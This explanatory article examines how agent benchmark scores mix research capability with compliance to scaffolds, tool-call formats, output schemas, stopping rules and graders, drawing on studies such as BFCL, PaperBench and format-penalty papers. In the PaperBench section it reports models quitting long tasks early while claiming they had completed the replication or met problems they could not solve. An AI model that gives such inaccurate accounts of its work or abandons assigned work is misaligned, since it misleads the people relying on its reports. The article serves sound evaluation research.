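# Whether agent benchmark scores measure research capability or compliance with prescribed procedures and tool formats

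## How an agent benchmark produces a score

An agent benchmark tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving it tasks and tools for doing them. A task may be to fix a bug in a program, change a customer's airline booking, or find a fact that takes several web searches. The model acts, sees what happened and acts again, sometimes for dozens of steps, and a grader scores what it has produced by the end. Earlier tests mostly asked a model one question and checked one reply. Developers quote agent benchmark scores when they release models, and policymakers treat them as evidence of what the models can do.

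A language model only turns text into text, so it needs software around it to run searches, feed back the results and decide when the run is over. This software is called the *scaffold*, or often the *harness*. An *agent* is a model running in a loop inside a scaffold. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and model together. Many benchmarks also prescribe how the agent should work, including the syntax of its requests, the phases it should go through and the number of searches it should make. The score then depends on both how well the model does research and how closely it follows these instructions.

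### One question, from prompt to grade

One example shows where research capability and compliance with procedure get mixed. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, a question from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. The question was who now heads the secondary school attended by the president of the country with the world's largest chicken-shaped building. The building is in the Philippines, whose president, Bongbong Marcos, went to Worth School in England, and the benchmark's answer is Stuart McPherson. The model was tested once with saved copies of the web pages and once on the live web.

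The model receives a *system prompt* before the question, a block of standing instructions about the agent's role and how it should work. BFCL's is about 200 words long and mainly fixes the format of the model's requests. The prompt of smolagents, a general-purpose scaffold, exceeds 2,000 words and includes worked examples, a survey of known and missing facts, and a planning procedure. A run can already fail at this stage. The company that serves the model may block the prompt. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, can reject a request that OpenAI's own interface accepts, and in the results this looks like an incompetent agent. The instructions may also omit something the grader requires. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location.

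The model receives a list of tools along with the prompt, here a web search and a page fetcher. Each tool has a name and a *schema*, a formal statement of the arguments it takes. Providers accept different schemas, so a definition that works with Google's software can make OpenAI's interface return an error before the model produces any output. Even a valid schema may be unfamiliar to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company has trained Claude on certain exact tool signatures, and that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

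The model then replies. If it needs a tool, its reply contains a *tool call*, a message in a fixed syntax. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of a call as an identifier, the tool's name and an input that fits the schema. The scaffold, not the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Replies can break off for reasons unrelated to the task. When Epoch AI, a research group, compared companies that serve open models, some returned empty or truncated replies that had not reached the length limit, and others applied a lower limit than they advertised. Models also sometimes announce a tool call but don't make it, and a simple scaffold treats such a reply as the end of the work.

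The scaffold then has to recognise the call. Some models send calls through a dedicated channel, while others write them in ordinary text and a parser has to extract them. If the model leaves a stray comma in a request for Worth School's staff page, a strict parser records a failed call, while a lenient one removes the comma and fetches the page.

The live run went wrong during execution. With the saved pages, the agent opened one Worth School page announcing an incoming head, Ben Pennington, and another on which the current head, McPherson, welcomed visitors. It told the two apart and answered correctly in eight steps. On the live web, the school's site returned a "403 Forbidden" error for every request. Both runs used the same model, prompt, tools and step budget.

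Even a successful call can return misleading information. On another BFCL question, about the richest person in the country that produces the world's most expensive tea, the live search engine returned an out-of-date summary of a Wikipedia page, and the agent repeated the outdated name. The scaffold also determines how results are presented to the model. Smolagents labels errors as errors, whereas BFCL passes them on as ordinary text, which makes it harder for the agent to recover. If the conversation grows longer than the model can take in at once, a scaffold that discards the oldest messages may discard the one that named the school.

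Every run needs a stopping rule. *Agent Basics*, part of the manual for the UK government's AI Security Institute's testing software, describes settings that limit the number of messages, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and submissions. The live Worth School run hit its limit after 20 steps. By then the agent had used the name Stuart McPherson in its search queries, but it had no page to confirm the name and did not give it as its answer, whereas a less careful agent would have guessed and scored.

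Agents often have to submit their answers through a tool call. A model that writes the correct answer in its closing paragraph but never calls the submission tool may have submitted nothing. UK AISI's standard agent loop, documented in *ReAct Agent*, guards against this by automatically reminding the model to continue or submit. The loop allows one attempt by default, but it can be set to mark each answer immediately and let the agent try again if it is wrong. Allowing three attempts can turn a failure into a success with no change in the model.

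The last step is grading, which here means comparing the agent's answer with the stored name. A grader that accepts only "Stuart McPherson" will fail "Mr S. McPherson". Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in which the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. It also cites tasks from METR, an independent evaluator, whose instructions set a target score while the grading required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the target. Graders can also crash. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, lost 13 trials this way because two of its scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used.

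### What a leaderboard holds fixed

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write the score as S(m, c, j), the result that model m obtains under scaffold c when graded by scorer j. For a whole benchmark, S is the average over all tasks. This notation covers most of the failures above. Filters, parsers and step limits affect the score through c, and an overly exact comparison affects it through j. The notation omits the state of the web on the day of the run, which determined the Worth School result.

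A leaderboard runs every model m with the same scaffold c₀ and scorer j₀, and reports the score S(m, c₀, j₀) for each. Keeping the scaffold and scorer fixed is ordinary experimental control. If only the model changes from row to row, the model must account for any difference in scores, but that difference may not hold with another scaffold or scorer.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separate the parts statistically. In a simplified version of their model, with the scorer held fixed,

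S(m, c) = average + a(m) + b(c) + d(m, c).

Here a(m) is what the model contributes under any scaffold, b(c) is what the scaffold adds for every model alike, and d(m, c) is the effect of how well this model suits this scaffold. Subtracting one model's score from another's under the same scaffold cancels b(c) but not the d terms. Suppose model A scores 60 and model B 50 under one scaffold, while under a second scaffold A scores 55 and B 65. Both models average 57.5 across the two scaffolds. A leaderboard that uses only the first would show a ten-point lead for A, all of it from d. Testing on more tasks under that scaffold would measure the lead more precisely but would not remove the effect of d.

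The absolute score transfers even less well because it also includes b(c). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people read the same number as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress on the benchmark, and as a property of the complete agent. As usually reported, the number supports only the last of these readings. S can identify a model's own ability under stricter conditions, roughly that the model makes the decisions that matter and the scorer checks whether the result is right.

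### Research capability, compliance and construct validity

*Research capability* is the ability to find evidence, reason from it, test ideas and reach a correct result. *Compliance* is doing the work in the prescribed way, whether or not the result is right. An agent can show one without the other. If the instructions say to consult five sources, an agent that correctly identifies McPherson from two has shown capability without compliance, while one that consults five and names the incoming head has complied but reached the wrong result.

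A score that mixes research capability with compliance may be good or bad, depending on what its users want to conclude from it. Psychologists call this a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It differs from reliability, which is agreement between repeated measurements. A scorer that awards marks for section headings is perfectly reliable because it gives the same report the same mark every time, but the mark does not measure whether the report is correct.

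*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates a completed task. A procedural rule can undermine either one. A capable agent may fail because it runs out of steps while obeying the rule, and a finished task may get a failing grade because required documentation is missing. Errors can also favour the agent. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some requests are deliberately impossible and the grader counted an empty response as a refusal.

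Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required structured output formats, which can be hard for models to produce whatever the task. They advise benchmark designers to test format skills separately and to allow retries, so that a formatting error is not counted as a failure at the task. In a footnote, Zhu, Jin and colleagues instead count an ignored format requirement as a true failure, because users often specify formats. Both positions are reasonable, but for different claims. The format matters to someone choosing an agent to feed a database, but not to someone asking whether a model can trace a headmaster. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) offers a way to serve both purposes by treating task handling and policy compliance as separate attributes, each with its own human reference standard.

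### How strongly a benchmark can prescribe

Rules about procedure differ in how binding they are. For example, an agent may be ready to answer after three searches under a rule that it should search at least five times.

| Strength | Where the rule sits | What happens after three searches |
|---|---|---|
| Advised in the prompt | A recommendation in the instructions | The answer counts as usual |
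| Required in the prompt | A "must" in the instructions | The answer counts as usual, unless something else checks |
| Enforced by the scaffold | Code that runs during the task | The scaffold rejects the submission until the agent has searched twice more |
| Graded by the scorer | The marking scheme | The agent loses marks even if the answer is right |

Real systems combine these. The UK institute's default prompt recommends some reasoning before each action, but the loop enforces only the use of the submission tool and doesn't check for reasoning. BFCL's prompt uses "MUST" for the format of calls. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes the arguments of a call fit the schema, so that part of compliance no longer depends on the model. Anthropic's example marking scheme for a refund request requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation within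 ten turns. Anthropic also warns against grading agents on an exact sequence of tool calls, since they regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee.

Advice, requirements and enforcement all belong to c, and graded rules belong to j. How strictly a rule is imposed also determines what it can show about a model. A requirement in the prompt tests whether the model follows it. A rule enforced in code makes every model comply, so it cannot show which models would have complied without enforcement, although some may need more steps because of it.

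### How a prescription moves the score

A prescription can raise or lower S in three ways.

A prescribed procedure can improve the agent's work. Suppose the agent is asked when a bridge opened, and the prompt requires a second source. The first source gives 1931, the year construction began. The second gives the opening as 1934, and the agent corrects its answer.

A rule requiring a set number of sources can take effort away from the rest of the task. Suppose an agent has twelve tool calls to find a bridge's date and its designer, and the rule requires ten sources. The agent finds the date after two calls and uses eight more to confirm it. The two remaining calls are not enough to find the designer.

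A marking scheme can also award points for following a formatting rule. Suppose two agents do the same research and both answer 1934. If two of the ten points are for including the heading "Sources consulted", the agent that includes it scores ten and the other scores eight.

A rule can change a benchmark score by having points attached to it, by improving the agent's work, or by wasting the agent's effort. These effects can occur together and partly cancel, so an unchanged total does not mean that the rule had no effect. Marking the same submissions again with a scorer that ignores the rule removes the points that depend directly on it, leaving only its effect on the work. To tell improvement from wasted effort, an evaluator has to run the agent with and without the rule and read how it used its steps.

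## Tool-call syntax and required output formats

Most scaffolds require tool calls in JSON, a notation that puts named fields inside braces and quotation marks, and some benchmarks also require the final answer in JSON. A strict parser may reject a call over a stray comma, as in the Worth School example, while a well-formed call that searches for the wrong school runs and returns useless pages. The required structure can also worsen the model's reasoning, so that it gets a question wrong that it would have answered correctly in free text.

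The *format penalty* is the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a required syntax instead of free text. A simple comparison of scores also counts answers the grader could not read, so a study of reasoning has to exclude them. Searching for the wrong school is a research failure in any syntax, but an unreadable tool call or a format penalty may disappear when the scaffold changes.

### Unreadable calls and wrong calls

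*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) sorted the errors of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 200 BFCL tasks. Each task required the model to choose one of two to four functions and fill in its arguments. When the model answered immediately, it failed 56% of the tasks, mostly for reasons other than syntax. It chose the wrong function from the list in 30.5% of tasks, and chose the right function but gave it wrong arguments in 19.5%. Only 3% of its replies contained no readable call, and another 3% named a function that was not on offer.

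When a parser is strict, syntax alone can reduce a model's score to zero. In pilot runs for *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026), harmless additions to a reply could do this. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill began their replies with a block of reasoning, which the parser treated as malformed, and Llama-4-Scout wrapped its calls in Markdown code fences. The researchers changed the parser to remove both before the final runs. Llama-4-Scout still scored zero on one of the four benchmarks in every notation, including JSON, because it did not follow the reply protocol in the prompt. That score doesn't show whether the model could have picked the right tools.

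Some scaffolds accept more than one tool-call syntax. The parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tries several in turn, including Python-style calls, XML tags and JSON with alternative field names. If none of them works, it records an omitted tool call, so the benchmark's error counts don't distinguish unreadable calls from missing ones.

Errors in extracting answers can also inflate the format penalty. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) first used fixed rules to extract and grade answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rules missed many correct answers in structured replies, such as "10%" where the stored answer was 10. When a language model instead judged whether the two answers were equivalent, the average penalty fell from 10.1 percentage points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring rules.

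### Separating the instructions from the format

A prompt that requires JSON is usually longer than one that allows free text and often asks for more content. If accuracy falls, either the extra instructions or the notation could be the cause. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, June 2026) used a third prompt to separate the two.

Fan's free-text prompt has 82 characters and tells the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt has 1,774. It requires a restatement of the problem, lists of known and unknown values, a strategy, likely pitfalls, steps with a check on each, an alternative method and a final answer, and it forbids any text outside the JSON object. The control, called detailed prose, requests the same content under plain headings in 1,280 characters. The total loss then splits into two parts:

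free text − JSON = (free text − detailed prose) + (detailed prose − JSON).

The first difference on the right is the drop in performance due to the instructions, and the second is the drop due to the format. An XML prompt with the same fields as the JSON prompt tests whether the effect is specific to JSON.

Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The five benchmarks cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection (MATH-Hard), logical deduction, tracking objects that people swap, and graduate-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro). The prose control matters most on MATH-Hard, where Fan used 100 problems and averaged three runs.

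| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36.2 points, 8.0 from the instructions and 28.2 from the format. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 from the instructions and 19 from the format, while Sonnet lost almost nothing from either. GPT-4o fell from 56.2% to 44.0% with JSON, but Fan gives no prose score for that model. XML produced similar losses.

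Requiring JSON output changed accuracy by at most four points on school arithmetic, where every model scored at least 90% in free text. On other tasks, the effect depended on the model and the subject. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on object tracking and 19 on MMLU-Pro. Haiku gained slightly on MMLU-Pro overall, but it gained 15 points in law and lost 13 in physics. Fan suggests that the schema helped in law by making the model go through the options one by one, and hurt in physics, where the answer needs a continuous derivation.

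Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for the same capacity, so a model with capacity to spare loses nothing. Free-text accuracy does not show how much capacity a model has to spare. Sonnet and Haiku were nearly equal on MATH-Hard, but on problems both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Across the four models and the four harder benchmarks, models tended to lose less accuracy from answering in JSON on one benchmark if they did better on the other three. This fits the explanation, although Fan only infers capacity from accuracy and solution length.

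### Output limits and the size of the schema

Much of Haiku's loss came from truncated replies. Fan capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, and under JSON Haiku reached the cap on 49% of problems and got nearly all of those wrong. When Fan's grader found no final-answer field, it took the last number in the reply, so a truncated reply could still yield a number and did not count as a parsing failure. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free text. The split of 8.0 and 28.2 points therefore holds only at the smaller cap, and most of the 28.2 points are due to truncation. Fan did not repeat the prose control at the larger cap, so there is no equivalent split for it.

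GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that a format can damage reasoning, because the model never reached the cap and quadrupling the cap raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%.

Fan also varied the schema. The smallest version with room for reasoning has one field for reasoning and one for the answer. A medium version has fields for an approach, a list of steps and an answer, and the full version is the 1,774-character prompt. Fan ran these tests as a separate batch, so the free-text scores differ slightly from those above.

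| Model | Free text | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps, answer | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

Requiring two fields did not measurably lower these models' scores. The full schema lowered three models' scores substantially and may have lowered Sonnet's too. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the full schema, it scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original score of 93%. But because the change affected only results with the longest schema, anyone using the model at that time would still have faced a format penalty. It is therefore less certain than the first table suggests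 that Sonnet is unaffected by the full schema.

### Why studies of the format penalty disagree

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made the first systematic comparison of output format rules, using models of the GPT-3.5 generation. Stricter rules generally hurt reasoning more, although JSON often helped when the model only had to choose a category from a list. Some of the largest losses may come from parsing errors rather than worse reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on school arithmetic with a fixed JSON schema, but 60% of its JSON replies on that benchmark had parsing errors. Parsing errors are less likely to explain LLaMA 3 8B's 38-point loss in JSON on a task of joining the last letters of several words, where its parsing error rate was only 0.15%.

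Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They varied the format and the wording of the instructions separately and found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight datasets in three formats), each counted twice because it was judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the looser threshold, three of the 24 comparisons showed an effect. In one of them, YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%.

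Some of the null results are weak evidence. One dataset has only 40 questions, and GPT-4o's rise from 25% to 33% on it under JSON was not statistically significant. Some other models were less stable. GPT-4.1's score for tracking swapped objects fell from 98.5% to 85.9% in JSON, and small open models showed effects in 7 of 24 results. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was unaffected.

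In April 2026, Lee and colleagues tested ten models on three reasoning benchmarks with four output formats. When only the prompt requested the format, all six open models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. GPT-5-nano, an older closed model, lost 5.2 points. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained one to three points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's study and none in Lee and colleagues' study. Differences in set-up explain most of the gap. Haiku lost the 36 points with Fan's full schema and a cap of 2,048 tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues used a two-field schema and a cap of 8,192. Fan's own two-field schema did not lower Haiku's score either. Yuan and colleagues also used one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The findings of little or no penalty therefore apply to small schemas with room for reasoning, and they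 are weak evidence about a benchmark that requires a report template with a dozen compulsory fields.

Fan also disputes that the strongest closed models are immune to format penalties, citing Claude Opus 4.7's results on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its score fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. Ten problems were right only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.092). A four-point loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, was not significant either. Pooling the two benchmarks gives a significant result, but Fan labels that test exploratory, and the significance disappears when a third, much harder benchmark is added. When Opus could think privately before answering, the AIME loss shrank to 2.3 points. These results make a small penalty for Opus plausible but do not establish it.

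Lee and colleagues also asked whether accuracy falls because a format is requested or because it is enforced. *Constrained decoding* enforces a format by blocking any token that would break the required syntax. In the open models, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of them showed it with the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy, which went from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text.

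Enforcing an output format occasionally does serious harm. With enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on MATH-500 because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. But the same model gained 13.5 points on logic puzzles when the prompt requested JSON without enforcement. Lee and colleagues found that its free-text failures there were mostly real reasoning errors, and suggest that the template helped it work through the constraints more reliably.

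Accuracy on questions with one right answer measures only part of research capability. When Lee and colleagues required LaTeX, a typesetting language, Qwen3-8B's writing quality score fell 13.7 points from 51.5%. It still fell 10.1 points when the judge saw only the extracted prose. Formats may also narrow the range of ideas. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), models responded to prompts with many equally valid answers, such as naming a tree. On average, they gave more conventional answers in structured formats than in prose, although the change was significant for only six of the 44 models individually.

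### Delayed formatting

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, a model should do better when it reasons first and formats afterwards. Fan tested this with a prompt that told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language, then convert the solution to JSON in the same reply. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once and 89.0% in free text. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% and 59.6%. Formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

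The delayed prompt also required a much smaller JSON object than the full schema, containing only a restatement, a list of steps and an answer. Haiku scored 86.0% on a schema of similar size without delay, so the smaller schema could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% on that schema, which suggests that the delay helped it, although Fan ran the two tests at different times.

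In a cleaner test, Lee and colleagues had the model answer in free text, then used a second call to convert the answer to the required format. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved performance in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Letting the model think privately before a single formatted reply improved performance in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. Tam and colleagues had found in 2024 that two-step conversion kept nearly all of the free-text accuracy, apart from occasional conversion errors by LLaMA 3 8B.

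A benchmark designer can take formatting out of a research score by letting the agent submit its findings in prose and using a separate step to put them into the required fields. This adds a model call and some risk of conversion errors. The difference between the score with this step and the score for direct submission estimates how much of the agent's failure comes from the format.

### Forced function calling

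*Function calling* is the feature of a provider's interface that describes tools to the model and receives its calls. Developers can usually either force the model to make a call or let it decide. Fan compared several output settings for GPT-4o-mini on MATH-Hard. The model scored 60% in free text, 51% in a mode that guarantees valid JSON without fixing the fields, 34% with the full schema, and 10% when forced to submit its answer through a function call.

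Fan calls the fall to 10% an interface bottleneck. GPT-4o-mini works through problems in its visible text, but under the forced setting it sent only the arguments of the tool call, so it had nowhere to work out the answer first. Its median reply shrank from 752 tokens to 328.

The other settings support this explanation. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. When it could reason in one turn and submit through the tool in the next, it scored 59%. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning and the call in the same reply when the call was optional, and scored 57%, about the same as in free text. A plain JSON prompt can have the same effect as a forced call. GPT-4o fell to 17% when the schema had an answer field but no reasoning field. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, in JSON mode on the last-letter task, always put the answer field before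 the reasoning field, so any reasoning came too late to help.

A forced call therefore does the most harm when it is also the model's first chance to respond. A submission tool at the end of a run, like the one in the UK institute's agent loop, should do less harm if the model has worked out its answer in earlier turns. Forced calls should also do less harm to models that reason privately before every reply, although Fan did not test this.

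Reasoning for longer before a tool call can reduce accuracy. Qi varied how many tokens Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could use for reasoning before it had to write its call. Accuracy was 44.0% with no reasoning, 64.0% with 32 tokens, 51.5% with 128 and 25.0% with 256. The 7B version scored 40.5% with no reasoning, 82.5% with 32 tokens and 18.0% with 256.

In Qi's error counts for the smaller model, wrong choices from the list of functions fell from 30.5% to 1.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning. The model usually began this reasoning by identifying the function it needed. At 256 tokens, wrong choices rose to 28.0%, and the model called a function that did not exist in another 18.0% of tasks. In one task about displacement, it chose the right function after brief reasoning but invented one called find_max_value after long reasoning. Only 1.5% of replies at 256 tokens were unreadable, so almost all of the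 failures were well-formed calls with the wrong content.

These were small models choosing a single function, a task that needs little reasoning, so the results do not show that long reasoning hurts current large models. Phi-3-mini, from another model family, also did best at 32 tokens but did not fall below its score without reasoning. The results show that a scaffold that prescribes a fixed amount of reasoning before each call can greatly change a score, even with the same model and tools.

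### Alternative notations

JSON repeats field names and punctuation, which uses tokens. TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) replaces most of the punctuation with indentation and tables, while TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation) defines a repeated structure once and then lists only the values. In May 2026, Kutschka and Geiger tested both in agent loops on four benchmarks with five configurations of open models. They varied the notation the model reads (tool descriptions and results) separately from the notation it writes (tool calls).

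This design separates reading from writing, much as Fan's prose control separates instructions from format. Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched on, scored 93.0% on BFCL in JSON. Its score fell by 2.8 points, to 90.2%, when it read TOON but wrote JSON, and by another 32.5 points, to 57.7%, when it had to write TOON as well. Most models' scores on tasks that required several calls at once also fell to almost zero. Kutschka and Geiger attribute this to training, in which the models saw far more tool calls in JSON than in any other notation.

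The format of a model's input can also affect its score. Mistral-Small-24B fell from 88.8% to 52.7% on BFCL when only its input was in TOON. On MCPToolBenchPP, another tool-use benchmark, the same change raised its score by 13 points, and TRON raised it by 17. The researchers hypothesize that less punctuation leaves a small model more attention for the task.

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) found smaller effects when agents read database descriptions from files and wrote queries. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON, a difference that was not statistically significant. Format mattered more for some models than for others. GPT-5.2 varied by less than two points across formats, while Llama-4-Scout scored 59% with JSON and 72% with Markdown. A leaderboard that used only JSON would therefore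 show a wider gap between those two models than one that used only Markdown.

### From single questions to long runs

The main experiments by Fan, Tam, Yuan and Lee all used self-contained questions. Qi's tasks involved one call, which the grader compared with a reference. None of these studies measured a format penalty over dozens of searches. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where the structure is part of what makes a call correct. Many calls in a research run are also simpler than Fan's full schema, because a search may need only a query. On this evidence, the risk of a format penalty is greatest when the agent has to submit its findings in a long template.

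Unreadable tool calls matter more in a long run because the agent has more chances to make one. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of being unreadable, independently of the others, and a task needs 30 calls. If the first unreadable call ends the run, the agent completes all 30 with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the scaffold returns an error and lets the agent try again, the agent needs about 31 attempts on average to complete them. The same model could therefore look unreliable in one scaffold and almost flawless in the other.

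Retrying a failed call does not always lead to a completed task. Kutschka and Geiger found that each failed call led to another round of reasoning, and these rounds could use more tokens than the compact notation had saved. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, writing TOON raised Qwen3-32B's token use by 41% and lowered its score from 5.7% to 1.1%, again with thinking switched on.

The format of a call can also determine how much an agent can do in one step. In programmatic tool calling, which *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares with JSON calls, the model writes a Python script that calls the tools, and the scaffold runs it. One script can loop through fifty records and add up a column. In the JSON format tested in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), the agent could make only one call per step and had to keep track of intermediate results in its conversation. When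 the researchers generated practice runs for agents, 25.76% of the discarded runs in JSON format had exhausted the step limit, compared with 0.02% of those in Python format. These percentages are not failure rates, because they cover only discarded runs. With the same step limit, an agent restricted to single JSON calls can fail a task that it would have had enough steps to finish in Python.

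## Mandated phases and rules about when to stop

A scaffold can also control the order of the work. It may prompt the agent for a plan before the first action, allow only one action per turn, or give the agent no way to finish early.

A model can ignore some of these rules. If the prompt only asks for a plan, the model can start acting at once. Rules about planning turns are stricter. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) uses one prompt that makes the model write a new plan at regular intervals and another that forbids any text except a single action. Even when the model has to write a plan, it can depart from it later. A scaffold can enforce a limit of one tool call per turn by running only one, although a model with a command line can put many commands into one script. If the scaffold offers no way to submit, the model cannot end the run, but it can still waste the remaining time.

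### PaperBench and its two scaffolds

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) shows how much a stopping rule can matter. Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent a machine-learning paper from the 2024 ICML conference and asks it to reproduce the main results with code written from scratch. The agent may browse the web but may not use the paper's original code. It must submit a script that runs everything, and the evaluators execute that script on a fresh machine.

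A language model, o3-mini, then marks the submission against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped write. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, which the agent does not see. Some requirements check whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its results match the paper's. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

The first scaffold, BasicAgent, runs until the model calls an "end task" tool or 12 hours have passed. Its prompt told models to build the solution bit by bit, keep working until time ran out and not stop before they had replicated the whole paper. Even so, in the logs the researchers read, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that it had completed the replication or that it had met a problem it could not solve.

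IterativeAgent, the second scaffold, has no "end task" tool. At every turn, the model receives an instruction to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. If it replies without a tool call, it receives an automatic message that plenty of time remains and that it should continue with the most important parts. The researchers also rewrote the system prompt, adding advice on keeping the code tidy and dropping a warning to replicate the whole paper rather than a minimal example.

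| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |

Newer models have long since overtaken all three, but the results still show that a change of scaffold can reverse a ranking. Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent and trailed it by 8.3 with IterativeAgent. The standard errors were all below one point, so a leaderboard using either scaffold would have shown a clear winner. With IterativeAgent, o1's average rose on all 20 papers, while Claude's fell on 14. The gain for o3-mini was less even, with more than a third of it coming from one paper, on which its score rose from 2.0% to 45.5%.

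### Persistence, prompts and research ability

The simplest explanation of o1's gain is that BasicAgent partly measured whether a model kept working. This fits the logs and a 36-hour run with IterativeAgent, in which o1 made most of its progress in the first hour and finished at 26.0%, barely above its 12-hour score. Keeping o1 working for a fairly short time may therefore have been enough to produce most of the gain.

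The extra work produced more code but almost no extra results. With IterativeAgent, o1 met 43.3% of the code-writing requirements, up from 19.5%. Its score for running experiments fell from 5.7% to 4.5%, and its score for matching the paper's results stayed at 0.0%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with or studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9% on the same three measures. The rise in o1's total is weak evidence that it could replicate research, whichever scaffold gives the fairer score.

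Early stopping cannot easily explain why Claude got worse, because Claude already seldom stopped early. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's o-series models better, and that Claude would beat o1 again if they kept BasicAgent's prompts and only prevented Claude from ending the run, but they did not test this. Because they changed the prompts and removed the exit together, their results don't show how much either change contributed. Separating the effects would take two more conditions, the old prompts without an exit and the new prompts with one. The idea that IterativeAgent favours OpenAI's models also rests on a comparison with only one model from another company.

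One could object that persistence is part of research ability, so a scaffold should not supply it. The task instructions told agents to use all the available time, and a researcher who abandons a 12-hour job after an hour has not done it. o1's lower score is more useful to someone who plans to leave an agent unattended.

However, most models that ended early justified stopping by claiming that their instructions required only a partial reproduction. This reading had some basis, since the instructions also stated that the agent might not complete everything and would receive partial credit. A model that stops for this reason has misunderstood what the evaluator wants and may still be able to do the remaining work. Its BasicAgent score fairly measures its unattended performance but is a poor estimate of what it could do if told to continue.

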